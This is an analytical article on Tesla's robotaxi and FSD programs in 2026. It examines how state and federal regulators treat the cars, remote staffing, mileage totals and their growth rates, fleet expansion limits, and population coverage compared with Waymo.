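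Texas relies on the company's own declaration that its cars can operate at Level 4, and does not make that check itself. The state's conditions for commercial operation, as listed in TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), do not cover the number of remote staff, their training or the delay on their connection.

The state's power to act on bad driving is also narrow. According to the TxDMV sheet for police officers, the department can act against an authorized company only if a vehicle is driving in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. Hitting a dumpster at 1 mph would probably not meet that standard.

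Federal paperwork does not certify the cars as Level 4 either. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) refers to the cars' "Automated Driving System", the term for Level 3 and above, and estimates that the petition covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency uses that term to decide which rules and reporting requirements apply, and it has not tested whether the cars can always reach a safe stop.

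### The 1.74 million cars with a customer at the wheel

Customers' cars have the most supervision. Every car with an FSD (Supervised) subscription still needs a supervising driver. There were 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with one.

The person supervising can also cause a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver had been using FSD around that time. The NTSB confirmed that the accelerator was pressed all the way down (Pearl, 2026, *NTSB Confirms Texas Tesla Had 100% Floored Accelerator Pedal During Fatal Crash*), and Elluswamy said this had overridden the software. Drivers also prevent crashes that the software would have caused, but these don't appear in crash reports.

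Owners try to document some of those cases with the FSD Community Tracker, the volunteer project that recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in July 2025. Drivers enter problems on the car's touchscreen as they happen and upload them later, and the project recognizes its top contributors each week, according to Hetzner. Musk has cited the tracker as proof of progress but has not released Tesla's own disengagement data.

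The 340-mile figure is for version 13.2.9 of the software, which Tesla released in May 2025 and has since replaced, so it should not be quoted as the current rate. A newer figure would need to be reported with the software version and the mix of city and highway driving, and it still would not be a driverless crash rate.

Suppose that drivers make a critical intervention every *D* miles and that a share *q* of those interventions prevents a crash. Without the driver, the car would have one of those crashes every *D*/*q* miles. With *D* at 340, the result depends almost entirely on *q*:

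| Share of critical interventions that prevented a crash | Miles between those crashes without a driver |
|---|---|
| 100% | 340 |
| 10% | 3,400 |
| 1% | 34,000 |
| 0.1% | 340,000 |

Nobody knows *q*, because the intervention prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. When a careful driver brakes early, the software might still have stopped in time, or another car might have swerved out of the way. The formula also leaves out crashes that the driver fails to prevent, and it assumes that a driverless car would do what the customer's car was about to do. A robotaxi might stop and request help instead, blocking traffic rather than crashing.

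Tesla's driverless cars covered about 1 million miles in September 2026, and Motorhead counts six driverless crashes that month. At the older rate of one critical event every 340 miles, the cars would have had about 2,900 such events with nobody aboard to intervene, so that rate can't be read as one driverless crash every 340 miles. The newer software may be far better, the taxis' streets may be easier, or most critical interventions may never have been close to a crash. All three could be true, and these totals aren't enough to tell them apart.

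### How many staff per car, doing what, and who reports it

The Road to Autonomy's July 2026 newsletter, *Not All Miles Are Created Equal*, proposes calling a trip "unsupervised" only if the car has no safety driver or front-seat observer. Riders could easily check whether a trip meets that definition. The newsletter also asks companies to publish running totals of supervised and unsupervised miles. It says that adding a human who can take control makes a trip supervised, but does not explain whether that includes someone working remotely. If it does, Tesla's driverless service might not qualify as unsupervised.

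Counting staff per car avoids some of that argument over words. Waymo's figures from February work out to about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty. Its cars were giving more than 400,000 rides and driving more than 4 million miles a week, while keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would provide 11,760 hours of work a week. That is less than two minutes per ride even if the agents were never idle, so the agents could not have been driving the cars or watching them continuously.

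Staffing matters for a fleet of millions. By the same numbers, Waymo had one agent-hour for about every 340 miles; the match with the tracker's figure is a coincidence. If Tesla's 1.74 million subscribers each drove 35 miles a day without supervision, the same staffing rate would require an average of about 7,500 agents on duty. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile as the software improves, so the real number could be much lower. A company whose cars needed ten times as much help would need about 75,000 agents.

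Tesla has not published enough to make this calculation for its fleet. In its letter, Tesla named Austin and Palo Alto as its remote centers but did not say how many people work there. The letter also predates service in Dallas, Houston and Florida. Tesla did not answer the question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part, although two had already happened. Waymo declined to answer that question too, and none of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

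The public learns about remote work on the cars mainly from companies' answers to senators and their crash reports, and a crash report may leave it out. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi with two riders hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, and one rider reported seeking medical care. The summary in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* does not mention whether anyone was connected to the car remotely.

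A useful public report would give the number of cars in service, employees riding in them and remote staff on duty for each city and month. It would also include how often the remote staff gave advice and how often they drove the cars. Regulators could check a sample of these figures against the session logs that both Tesla and Waymo say they keep.

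## Driverless miles and what their growth implies

Tesla reported 380,000 driverless miles on 22 July 2026 and 10 million "autonomous" miles on 2 December. If both totals count the same kind of driving, Tesla covered 96% of the distance in the 19 weeks between the two reports. Mileage is a better guide to activity than a list of vehicles, because parked cars add no miles. But it is easy to misread, because companies count different kinds of driving and publish their totals on different dates.

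### What a mileage total can include

Suppose a robotaxi drives 2 miles empty to a pickup, carries the rider 5 miles, and then drives another mile empty to a charger. It has covered 8 driverless miles, 5 of them paid. If an employee then rides along for 10 miles of testing in a new neighborhood, the car has covered 18 autonomous miles. A headline could accurately use any of these three numbers.

Tesla published cumulative paid miles for the first year. Robotaxi Tracker lists 7,000 by 23 July 2025, 250,000 by 22 October and 650,000 by 28 January 2026, and the total was about 2.5 million by July 2026. An employee was in the car for most of that distance. Tesla's newer figures count miles driven without a safety monitor. They may include empty trips and testing, so subtracting them from the paid miles gives only a rough figure for supervised driving.

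Waymo publishes "rider-only" miles, meaning miles driven without a human driver, including trips an empty car makes to a pickup. Rider-only miles are the closest match to Tesla's miles without a monitor, although neither figure shows how many people the cars carried.

The largest Tesla mileage total in circulation is for customers' cars, which had driven more than 12 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) by July 2026, according to The Road to Autonomy. That is about 1,200 times the December robotaxi figure, and a customer was responsible for the driving on all of those miles.

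### Tesla's total since January

Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles on its July earnings call. Elluswamy told investors that the total was compounding from week to week and that he expected this to continue through the year (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He announced the first million at the Cybercab's launch event on 3 September (Electrek, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla did not break that million down by city (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

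On 22 October Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report, with a total of 4.99 million kilometers, or about 3.1 million miles, up to 18 October. A DoNews summary of the report lists California among the states covered, even though Tesla's cars there still have an employee at the wheel. The total probably excludes the supervised miles from earlier quarters, because adding them would have raised it by about 2 million, and it rose by only about 1.1 million in the first 18 days of October.

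| Date in 2026 | Miles without a monitor | Average per day since the previous date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | 2,100 (since 22 January) | Compton |
| 3 September | 1 million | 14,400 | Electrek |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million | 37,000 | 苏 |
| 18 October | About 3.1 million | 62,000 | DoNews |
| 2 December | 10 million, if all were driverless | 153,000 | Kothari |

Part of the early increase came from removing monitors from cars already in service. Electrek reported in September that paid mileage had been flat, at about 900,000 miles in each of the previous two quarters. That is about 9,900 miles a day, including the Bay Area, where Tesla could not remove the employee. Converting existing service could therefore explain much of the 14,400 driverless miles a day in late July and August. It explains almost none of the growth since then, because the fleet now drives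 many times as far as the whole service did in spring.

Tesla may also have changed what it counts. It has not said whether its totals include test driving by empty Cybercabs, which started before the car carried riders. If the September total included those tests and the July total did not, some of the jump came from the change in counting.

### Whether the 10 million miles were all driverless

Tesla published no breakdown of the 10 million miles. 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026) cites Tesla and calls them driverless miles, but the Chinese word it uses is also used loosely for autonomous driving and is part of the service's name. Arithmetic is therefore a better guide than the wording to how many of the miles were driverless.

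Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a monitor in the week to 18 October. At that rate they would have covered another 3.6 million miles by 2 December, for a total of about 6.7 million. Reaching 10 million required 6.9 million more miles in 45 days, so the weekly distance had to grow. If it grew by the same fraction *g* every week, then

558,000 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + … + (1 + *g*)⁶ + (3/7)(1 + *g*)⁷] = 6,900,000.

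The last term covers the three days from 30 November to 2 December. The solution is *g* ≈ 0.177, or growth of about 18% a week. Tesla's weekly reports for November should then look roughly like this:

| Period ending | Miles in the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October (reported) | 558,000 | 3.1 million |
| 25 October | 657,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 November | 773,000 | 4.5 million |
| 8 November | 910,000 | 5.4 million |
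| 15 November | 1.07 million | 6.5 million |
| 22 November | 1.26 million | 7.8 million |
| 29 November | 1.48 million | 9.3 million |
| 2 December (three days) | 750,000 | 10 million |

Growth of 18% a week is fast but believable. Tesla described its third-quarter weekly growth as double-digit, and its Austin mileage rose 30% in the week to 18 October.

A change to Tesla's public mileage counter supports the estimate. According to 常岩CY's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (2026), Tesla raised the counter's rate from 129,713 to 370,793 kilometers a day when it announced the 10 million miles, to reflect a larger fleet and longer hours. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) gives the new rate as 230,400 miles a day, or about 1.61 million a week. That is between the estimate of 1.48 million for the last full week of November and the estimated pace of 1.75 million for the week after.

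The counter's old rate suggests that it includes only miles driven without a monitor. That rate works out to about 564,000 miles a week, within about 1% of the distance that Tesla reported driving without a monitor in mid-October. If the counter had included the Bay Area's supervised rides, the rate should have been noticeably higher.

If the 10 million miles instead included the roughly 2.1 million that Tesla's robotaxis had driven with an employee aboard by July, the driverless total would be 7.9 million, and reaching it would have required growth of only about 8% a week. But the fleet would be covering about 900,000 miles a week in early December, little more than half of the counter's rate. Including the Bay Area's rides since July would widen the gap.

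Tesla's cars probably drove most or all of the 10 million miles without a monitor, though some of those miles may have been testing. Every figure in the check comes from Tesla. A weekly report for November that differed sharply from the table would be a reason to reconsider this conclusion.

The correction to the counter also shows a weakness in a proposal from The Road to Autonomy, which praised Tesla for publishing its mileage in real time and urged other companies to do the same. The counter appears to advance at a preset rate between corrections. If it had stayed at October's rate, it would have shown about 6.7 million miles on 2 December. A weekly total from vehicle logs would measure the miles driven.

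### A straight line fits too

The calculation assumed that the fleet's weekly mileage grew by a fixed percentage, and Tesla's executives describe it the same way. On the October earnings call, an analyst asked when Robotaxi would contribute meaningfully to revenue and profit if driverless miles kept growing at about 15% a week. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, answered in terms of exponential growth and pointed to 2027, according to 苏. Growth of 15% a week for a year would multiply the mileage by about 1,400.

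Linear growth fits the same data as well as compounding growth does. The counter's old and new rates average 155,500 miles a day, or about 7 million miles over 45 days, which is almost exactly the distance needed. If growth is linear, the fleet's weekly mileage has been rising by about 163,000 miles each week.

A straight line and steady growth of 17.7% a week both fit the past six weeks, but they give very different forecasts for the next year. The straight line gives about 10 million miles a week in December 2027, while 17.7% weekly growth gives 7.7 billion miles a week, or about 12% of all driving in the United States. Six weeks of data can't support a forecast that depends so heavily on the choice of curve.

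### Tesla and Waymo over the same months

Waymo averaged 3.9 million rider-only miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, seven times Tesla's best week up to mid-October, according to Lambert. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did across its entire network.

Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, while Tesla reports every week, so comparing their newest figures favors whichever company is growing faster. At Tesla's December rate of 1.61 million miles a week, Waymo would be ahead by only 2.4 to 1, assuming it had not grown since spring.

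Waymo's ride count gives a rough estimate of its current mileage. In February its cars drove about 10 miles per ride, including driving without passengers. At that distance per ride, its current 500,000 rides a week would come to about 5 million miles a week, roughly three times Tesla's December rate.

Waymo's lead over Tesla has shrunk very quickly since the second quarter, mostly because Tesla has grown. Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a monitor by 22 July. Even if it had driven all of them between April and June, it would have averaged 29,000 a week, so Waymo's lead then was more than 130 to 1.

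Lifetime totals are much further apart. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June, and it must have passed 350 million by early December even if its weekly mileage stopped growing. Autumn articles comparing it with Tesla often used an older figure of "over 200 million", which Waymo gave in August.

Kothari writes that Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, and concludes that Tesla's initial growth appears substantially faster. But Waymo reached that total by 2020 mostly with employees at the wheel, so it isn't comparable to a driverless total. If Tesla's December total is driverless, its growth was still faster than Waymo's when only driverless miles are counted. Waymo passed 1 million rider-only miles in early 2023 and took roughly another year to reach 10 million, while Tesla went from 1 million to 10 million in three months.

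### Who was ahead in Austin

In late October, Jason Scharf posted a chart on X showing that Tesla's weekly driverless mileage in Austin had passed Waymo's, and suggested that the battle for the city might already be over. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." The chart, from Robotaxi Tracker, used the companies' own figures. Tesla drove 438,000 miles without a monitor in the week to 18 October, compared with Waymo's 406,000.

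Waymo's 406,000 was its weekly average from April to June. Lambert pointed out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's spring average. The chart's caption gave both dates, but people who shared the picture could easily miss them.

Small changes in timing reverse the result. A week earlier, Tesla's Austin mileage was about 337,000, below Waymo's spring average. If Waymo's mileage in the city had grown by 8% since spring, it would have matched Tesla's in the week the chart showed. A fair comparison for April to June would put Waymo ahead by at least 14 to 1, even if every driverless mile Tesla had reported by late July was driven in Austin during those three months.

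The October evidence therefore didn't establish Musk's claim, but he may have been right, and Tesla is probably ahead in Austin now. Austin accounted for 78% of Tesla's driverless miles in mid-October. If that share still held in December, Tesla's December rate would put it at about 1.25 million miles a week there, and Waymo would have had to triple its spring mileage to keep up. Waymo's mileage for October to December, due around the end of March 2027, should settle the matter.

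The city's large share also matters for the national forecasts. Tesla's other driverless cities together accounted for about 120,000 miles in the week to 18 October. Most of the growth by then had come from adding cars to one city near Tesla's headquarters and factory, so it is little guide to how quickly Tesla can build up a service in the next 20 cities.

### Miles per car per day

Dividing daily mileage by fleet size is a quick test of whether both figures can be right. A city taxi averaging 15 miles an hour for 12 hours covers 180 miles. A result of 20 miles per car would suggest that most of the fleet is parked, and 1,000 would mean that the fleet count had missed most of the cars.

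*Tesla Robotaxi vs Waymo* (Hale, 2026) put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 cars, while The Next Web had reported nearly 4,000 in May. There is no reliable national count of Tesla's fleet, so the table uses Robotaxi Tracker's total and the Texas register.

| Company and period | Miles per day | Cars | Miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, April to June | 557,000 | About 3,000 (Hale) | 186 |
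| Waymo, April to June | 557,000 | Nearly 4,000 (The Next Web) | About 140 |
| Tesla, early December | 230,400 | Just over 1,300 logged by volunteers | About 177 |
| Tesla, early December | 230,400 | 1,958 on the Texas register | 118 |

Mismatched dates also distort this ratio. Electrek reported in early 2026 that Waymo had more than 2,500 cars. Dividing the spring mileage by that older number would give 223 miles per car, which would overstate how much each car drove.

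Tesla's figures are plausible, which further supports its December mileage. The ratio of 177 is probably too high, because volunteers have not logged every car. The 118 leaves out the Florida cars, but the total includes their miles, so the average per listed car would be lower if Florida kept a similar register. Neither figure is evidence that Tesla's working cars are much less busy than Waymo's.

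Tesla's recent growth came from both more cars and more miles per car. In September it averaged about 78 miles a day for each car on the Texas register. By early December its total daily mileage was about six times as high, because it had about four times as many cars and they averaged about one and a half times the distance. Longer hours and fewer idle cars can explain the extra distance per car.

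That source of growth will soon run out. A taxi can't drive 24 hours a day, because it has to charge, get cleaned and wait for riders. If Tesla's cars already drive nearly as far each day as Waymo's, further growth in Tesla's mileage will have to come mainly from adding cars.

### How Robotaxi Tracker fills in the days between totals

Before Tesla published weekly reports, it gave a cumulative total only every few months. Robotaxi Tracker built a model to estimate what happened in Austin between those dates. The April 2026 version treats Tesla's totals of paid miles as fixed points and uses volunteers' sightings to distribute the miles added between them.

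The model first counts the cars that seem to have been active each day, *A*. It then smooths the count, so that one busy weekend of sightings does not distort it:

*S*(today) = 0.25 × *A*(today) + 0.75 × *S*(yesterday).

If the count doubles overnight and stays there, the smoothed count rises by a quarter of the increase on the first day and by about three-quarters of it by the fifth. The model also applies a minimum fleet size for each phase of the service. It then divides the official mileage among the days in proportion to their smoothed counts. If Tesla reported 1,200 miles over four days and the smoothed counts were 10, 10, 20 and 20 cars, the model would assign 200 miles to each of the first two days and 400 to each of the others.

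The estimates depend only on the proportions between the daily counts, so an undercount doesn't affect them if volunteers miss the same share of cars each day. If volunteers had found only half of the cars on each of the four days, the counts would have been 5, 5, 10 and 10, and the estimates would be the same. But if more volunteers turn up for a launch, the model will assign too many miles to those days and too few to the others, though the total will still be correct.

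Estimates for days after the latest official total can't yet be corrected against a later one. For these days, the model multiplies the smoothed count by the recent mileage per active car and adjusts the result by up to 10% for the current trend. The published margin of error is 10% to 25%, which may be too narrow during a fast expansion. If the share of cars that volunteers had found fell from 60% to 40%, for example, the estimate would be a third too low.

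The model is most useful for the monitored service of 2025 and early 2026. It can't show when Tesla's first driverless miles took place, because its fixed points combine rides with and without a monitor. The weekly safety reports are better for the months since October.

### From 1,958 cars to a million

Tesla's registered Texas fleet doubled every 33.5 days on average from late May to mid-November. At that pace, it would reach a million cars around the start of October 2027. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, because Tesla has to build every car it adds unless it uses ones that customers already own.

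Growth rates can also be high because the starting number is small. In October, Musk said that the Cybercab fleet in Austin had grown tenfold in about a month, according to 苏. Tesla could do that by adding a few hundred cars, while a fleet of 100,000 would need another 900,000 to grow as much.

Tesla's Texas factory has installed capacity for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, or about 340 a day. That capacity does not limit the fleet's growth yet. Between 22 September and 26 November, the number of Cybercabs on the state's register rose by about 16 a day, which is 5% of capacity. But a fleet of *N* cars that doubles every 33.5 days has to add *N* × ln 2 / 33.5 cars a day, or about 2% of its size. If the fleet kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 16,500 cars in March 2027 and would then need the factory's full Cybercab capacity.

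Tesla could also use its other models. It has installed capacity for more than 375,000 Model Ys a year in Texas and more than 550,000 Model 3s and Model Ys in Fremont, California. The table assumes the fleet keeps doubling at the same pace until doubling requires every car the listed lines can build, and then grows by their full output.

| Cars that Tesla puts into the fleet | Capacity per year | Fleet size when capacity becomes the limit | Fleet reaches a million |
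|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercabs | 125,000 | 16,500, in March 2027 | Early 2035 |
| Cybercabs and all Texas Model Ys | 500,000 | 66,000, in May 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| Those, plus all Model 3s and Model Ys from Fremont | 1.05 million | 139,000, in June 2027 | Spring 2028 |

These dates don't account for cars that wear out. They are also based on factories running at full capacity, but Tesla's four plants built 457,387 Model 3s and Model Ys in the third quarter of 2026, about 81% of their installed capacity. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told investors that the slowest process or scarcest part limits output. Tesla built about 7,000 vehicles of all other models that quarter. If that total includes Cybercabs, as it should, Cybercab production was far below the 31,000 a quarter that the line is supposed to be able to make.

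If Tesla filled the fleet with Model Ys, it would have fewer to sell. It delivered more cars than it built in the third quarter and had its largest order backlog in four years, so it has no large stock of unsold cars to convert. The scenario in the bottom row of the table would leave almost no American-made Model 3s or Model Ys for customers to buy.

New factories would bring the dates forward. Tesla is expanding Cybercab production in Texas and wants to build 5 million vehicles of all kinds a year by about 2030. It had more than $45 billion in cash and investments at the end of September, enough to cover the roughly $30 billion that a million Cybercabs would cost at the retail price of $29,990. But Tesla would also have to pay for factories, depots and chargers, and it is already spending on robots, computing and chips.

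Tesla could get around the factory limit by using customers' cars, so the Hardware 3 failure and the delay to 2027 matter a lot to the forecast. Tesla has already built millions of cars with the newer computer. If their owners could add them to the fleet after a software update, the number of robotaxis could jump above any trend in the Texas register.

### Riders, chargers and staff

A million robotaxis each driving 118 miles a day, the lowest estimate for Tesla's cars in December, would cover 118 million miles a day. That is more than 200 times Waymo's daily distance in spring 2026. In Texas and Florida, it would be about 2 miles a day for every resident, including children and car owners. Tesla could spread the fleet over more states, but it would need permission to operate there and enough people who prefer a robotaxi to driving.

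Tesla would also need many more chargers. If a car travels 4 miles per kilowatt-hour and charges at an average of 75 kilowatts, it needs about 24 minutes of charging to drive 118 miles a day. If each charger were busy for 12 hours a day, a million cars would need about 33,000 chargers. Tesla had 84,465 Supercharger stalls worldwide at the end of September and had added just over 2,100 in three months. At that rate, building another 33,000 would take about four years. Slower chargers at depots would be cheaper, but Tesla would need more of them and space for them.

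Remote staffing at Waymo's February level, about one hour of work for every 340 miles, would require roughly 14,500 people on duty at any time. The software should need less help as it improves, so this is more of a warning than a forecast. Cleaning and recovering cars will be harder to automate and have to be done near the cars, so Tesla will have to find a building and hire a crew in each city, even though it can update the software everywhere overnight.

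Tesla can raise all of these limits with enough time and money. They still affect the pace of growth because a company does not usually double its chargers, depots and local crews every five weeks.

### What slowing growth would look like

Growth that starts fast and then meets a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, like the one that Musk described in April 2025. The simplest version is the logistic equation,

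d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of cars, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the size at which growth stops. When *N* is 5% of *K*, the fleet still grows at 95% of its initial percentage rate, so the early part of the curve looks exponential. The percentage rate then falls steadily, while the number of cars added each day keeps rising until the fleet reaches half its final size. After that, daily additions shrink too.

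The first sign of slowing is therefore a falling percentage, and it can appear while Tesla is still adding a record number of cars each week. The Texas registrations may show it:

| Period in 2026 | Cars added per day | Growth per week |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May to 1 September | 3 | 16% |
| 1 to 22 September | 8 | 15% |
| 22 September to 17 November | 18 | 15% |
| 17 November to 4 December | 27 | 11% |

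The drop to 11% is weak evidence that the fleet will level off below 10,000 cars, because the last period is only 17 days long and Tesla registers cars in batches. One more batch like the 285 Cybercabs it added on Thanksgiving would have raised the rate to about 18%. A fall that lasted two or three months would be much better evidence.

A fleet can grow again after a flat period. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026. Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter, which leaves about 49.9 million for the first, so its quarterly mileage grew by only about 2%. The real increase may have been somewhat larger, because the 2025 total lists only four cities and the later one may include more. By autumn, Waymo's weekly rides were well above their February level. Tesla's paid mileage was also flat in the first half of 2026, just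 before its fastest growth.

Tesla's weekly reports will soon show whether its mileage is growing linearly or exponentially. If weekly mileage keeps rising by about 163,000 miles each week, the fleet will be driving about 2.6 million miles a week in mid-January 2027. Growth of 17.7% a week would take it to about 4.3 million.

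## How much territory and population is served

Musk forecast that driverless Teslas would reach a quarter to half of the United States by the end of 2026. Mileage can't be used to check this, because a fleet can drive millions of miles a week inside one city. If he meant a share of the population, checking the forecast requires counting the people who could order a driverless Tesla and get one.

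The count should start with the people who live inside the geofence, not everyone in the metropolitan area whose name the service carries. It then has to leave out people the service does not reach in practice. A rough formula for the share of the country served at a typical moment is

*S* = (*P* × *b* × *h* × *a* × *r*) / *U*,

where *P* is the number of residents inside the map and *U* is the US population. The other terms are fractions: *b* is the share of those residents whose addresses the app accepts, *h* the share of the day when the service runs, *a* the share of requests during those hours that produce a car within a reasonable wait, and *r* the share of people whom the company allows to ride.

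The destination also has to be inside the service area, according to Tesla's rider guide, *Robotaxi*. If the service area contained half of a region's homes and half of its destinations, and people chose destinations at random, only a quarter of their trips would be possible. Most trips are short, so the real share would be higher, but a population figure still overstates how much of people's travel the service could handle.

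Percentages also depend on how the metropolitan area is defined. When Tesla opened in San Antonio in November, its service area had about 1 million residents, or 51% of the metropolitan region, according to *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026). The Census Bureau's metropolitan area had about 2.76 million residents in 2024, which would make the share 36%. The 51% probably refers to the continuously built-up area, which had about 2 million residents in the 2020 census.

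### Tesla's share in December 2026

The eight cities where Tesla runs a driverless service are in seven metropolitan areas, because Dallas and Fort Worth share one. Together these areas had 34.3 million residents in July 2024, about 10% of the US population of 340 million. This is an upper limit on the population served, and it is less than half of the lower figure in Musk's forecast.

The table compares it with the number of people inside Tesla's maps. The Houston figure comes from DoNews' *特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务区域扩大十倍* (2026), a machine-written news brief, so it is less reliable than a census count. For Austin, the table uses the 2020 population of the whole built-up area, 1.8 million. The other figures are estimates that assume 10,000 people per square mile in Miami and 5,000 in Dallas, Fort Worth, Orlando and Tampa.

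| Metropolitan area | Residents, 2024 | Tesla's map, square miles | Residents inside the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 8.3 million | 294 | 1.5 million |
| Houston | 7.8 million | 254 | 1.2 million |
| Miami | 6.5 million | 59 | 0.6 million |
| Tampa | 3.4 million | 24 | 0.1 million |
| Orlando | 2.9 million | 26 | 0.1 million |
| San Antonio | 2.8 million | 274 | 1.0 million |
| Austin | 2.6 million | 689 | 1.8 million |
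| Total | 34.3 million | 1,620 | 6.3 million |

Tesla's maps cover about 1.9% of the US population. The assumed densities are uncertain, but doubling them would raise the share only to about 2.5%. A quarter of the population is 85 million people, more than 13 times as many as the maps cover. To reach that many, Tesla would have to serve every resident of the ten largest metropolitan areas.

Coverage would still fall short of the forecast if the supervised Bay Area service were included. The San Francisco and San Jose metropolitan areas together have about 6.6 million residents, and adding all of them would raise the upper limit from 10% to 12%.

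The total can also change suddenly. IT之家 reported that Tesla enlarged its Austin map from 443 to 689 square miles in early December, adding Round Rock and reaching the edges of Leander and Georgetown. The map had covered about 272 square miles earlier in the year.

### Addresses that the app refuses

A company can draw a larger map without adding a car, and it doesn't have to accept every address inside the line. Koby Pierce, a Tesla enthusiast, used a phone emulator to test where the app would allow pickups and drop-offs in four Texas cities. Schock relays the results, which Not a Tesla App, a site for Tesla owners, published on 5 November:

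| City | Share of the mapped area that riders could book |
|---|---|
| Austin | 59% |
| Fort Worth | 73% |
| Houston | 74% |
| Dallas | 78% |

The exclusions included airports, rail crossings, parks and thinly populated land, so they removed a smaller share of the population than of the area. In Austin, 83% of the people inside the map could still use the service. If the same share applied to all of Tesla's current maps, about 5.2 million people, or 1.5% of the country, would live at addresses the app accepts. This estimate is rough because Pierce measured Austin before its last two expansions and did not test San Antonio or Florida.

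Some of the exclusions matter more than their size suggests. Ethan McKanna, who created Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in summer 2026, tried the Houston service after its October expansion. The app rejected a pickup in downtown Houston, well inside the published map, and quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block trip (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*). McKanna called it the most egregious example he had seen, but said that other companies' maps also include places they don't serve. Nobody appears to have published a test like Pierce's for Waymo, so reducing only Tesla's area would make a comparison of the two unfair.

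How useful a service area is also depends on which roads the cars can use. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported that a Cybercab rider in Austin said in September that a 10-minute trip had taken 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. Both ends of the trip were inside the service area, but few people would choose a taxi that took an hour longer than driving.

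### Waiting times and availability

If *n* idle cars are scattered at random over an area *A*, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is about ½√(*A*/*n*). Expanding a map tenfold without adding cars therefore makes the average wait about three times as long. Tesla did almost exactly this in Houston in October, expanding its map from about 25 square miles to 254. Lambert noted that 34 cars had been counted there at the time. If cars average 18 miles an hour and routes are 20% longer than a straight line, 34 idle cars would give an average wait of about 5 minutes across the new area. If 29 of them were busy or charging, the wait would be about 14 minutes.

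Robotaxi Tracker also uses the waiting times it collects to measure availability. It counts a sampled point as available only if the app gives a wait in minutes. "High demand", "unavailable" and technical errors all count as no service. The site's April method covers Austin but no other driverless city.

The availability percentage can mislead without the wait times, because it counts a point as available however long the wait. If 7 of 10 points return a time but 3 of those times are longer than 25 minutes, the site would report 70% availability, though someone willing to wait 25 minutes could get a car at only 4 points. The percentage can also leave out closing hours. Before Austin began 24-hour service in December 2025, the site excluded the nightly closure from 2 to 6 a.m., so 100% would have meant service for 20 hours a day. All eight driverless cities now have 24-hour service.

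In the most systematic press test, from April 2026, a Reuters reporter checked wait times for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin eight times a day for three weeks (*Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, 2026). No car was available in 27% of the checks. The wait exceeded 15 minutes about half the time and was at least 25 minutes in more than a quarter of the checks.

In Dallas, another Reuters reporter spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes by car. He searched for 36 minutes before the app offered a ride, which was 19 minutes away. The car then avoided the expressway and left him a 15-minute walk from City Hall. A support agent told him the area was restricted, although it was inside the map Tesla had posted. In Houston, a reporter got one ride, but the app canceled her second and showed no cars for the next half hour.

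These figures are poor guides to December because Tesla's fleet has grown so much. Tesla had 59 registered robotaxis in early June, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), and it has nearly 2,000 in Texas now. In spring, Austin had about 50 Teslas on 245 square miles, or one per 5 square miles. The 300 or more Cybercabs Tesla said were operating there in October would be one per 2.3 square miles of today's larger map, not counting Model Ys. Waits should have fallen unless demand grew just as fast.

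If April's 27% failure rate still applied everywhere, Tesla would be able to serve about 3.8 million people at a typical moment, or 1.1% of the country. If every request now succeeded, the share would be 1.5%. Better availability matters to riders in Austin, but it can't bring the national share close to 25%.

### Waymo by the same measure

In spring 2026, Waymo served 11 metropolitan regions, counting the Bay Area as one. These regions had about 64 million people in total, or 19% of the country. Waymo's maps covered more than 1,400 square miles, according to Electrek. At 5,000 to 7,000 people per square mile, a range that allows for dense areas in San Francisco and Los Angeles, that area would contain 7 to 10 million people, or 2% to 3% of the country. Waymo has added cities since then, so its share is probably higher now.

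Not all of those people could ride. Waymo's help page *Service areas*, in an archived copy from May, said the company was still "gradually adding riders" in Nashville, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. San Antonio opened to everyone in October. Electrek reported that waits in spring averaged 5.7 minutes for Waymo and more than 15 for Tesla.

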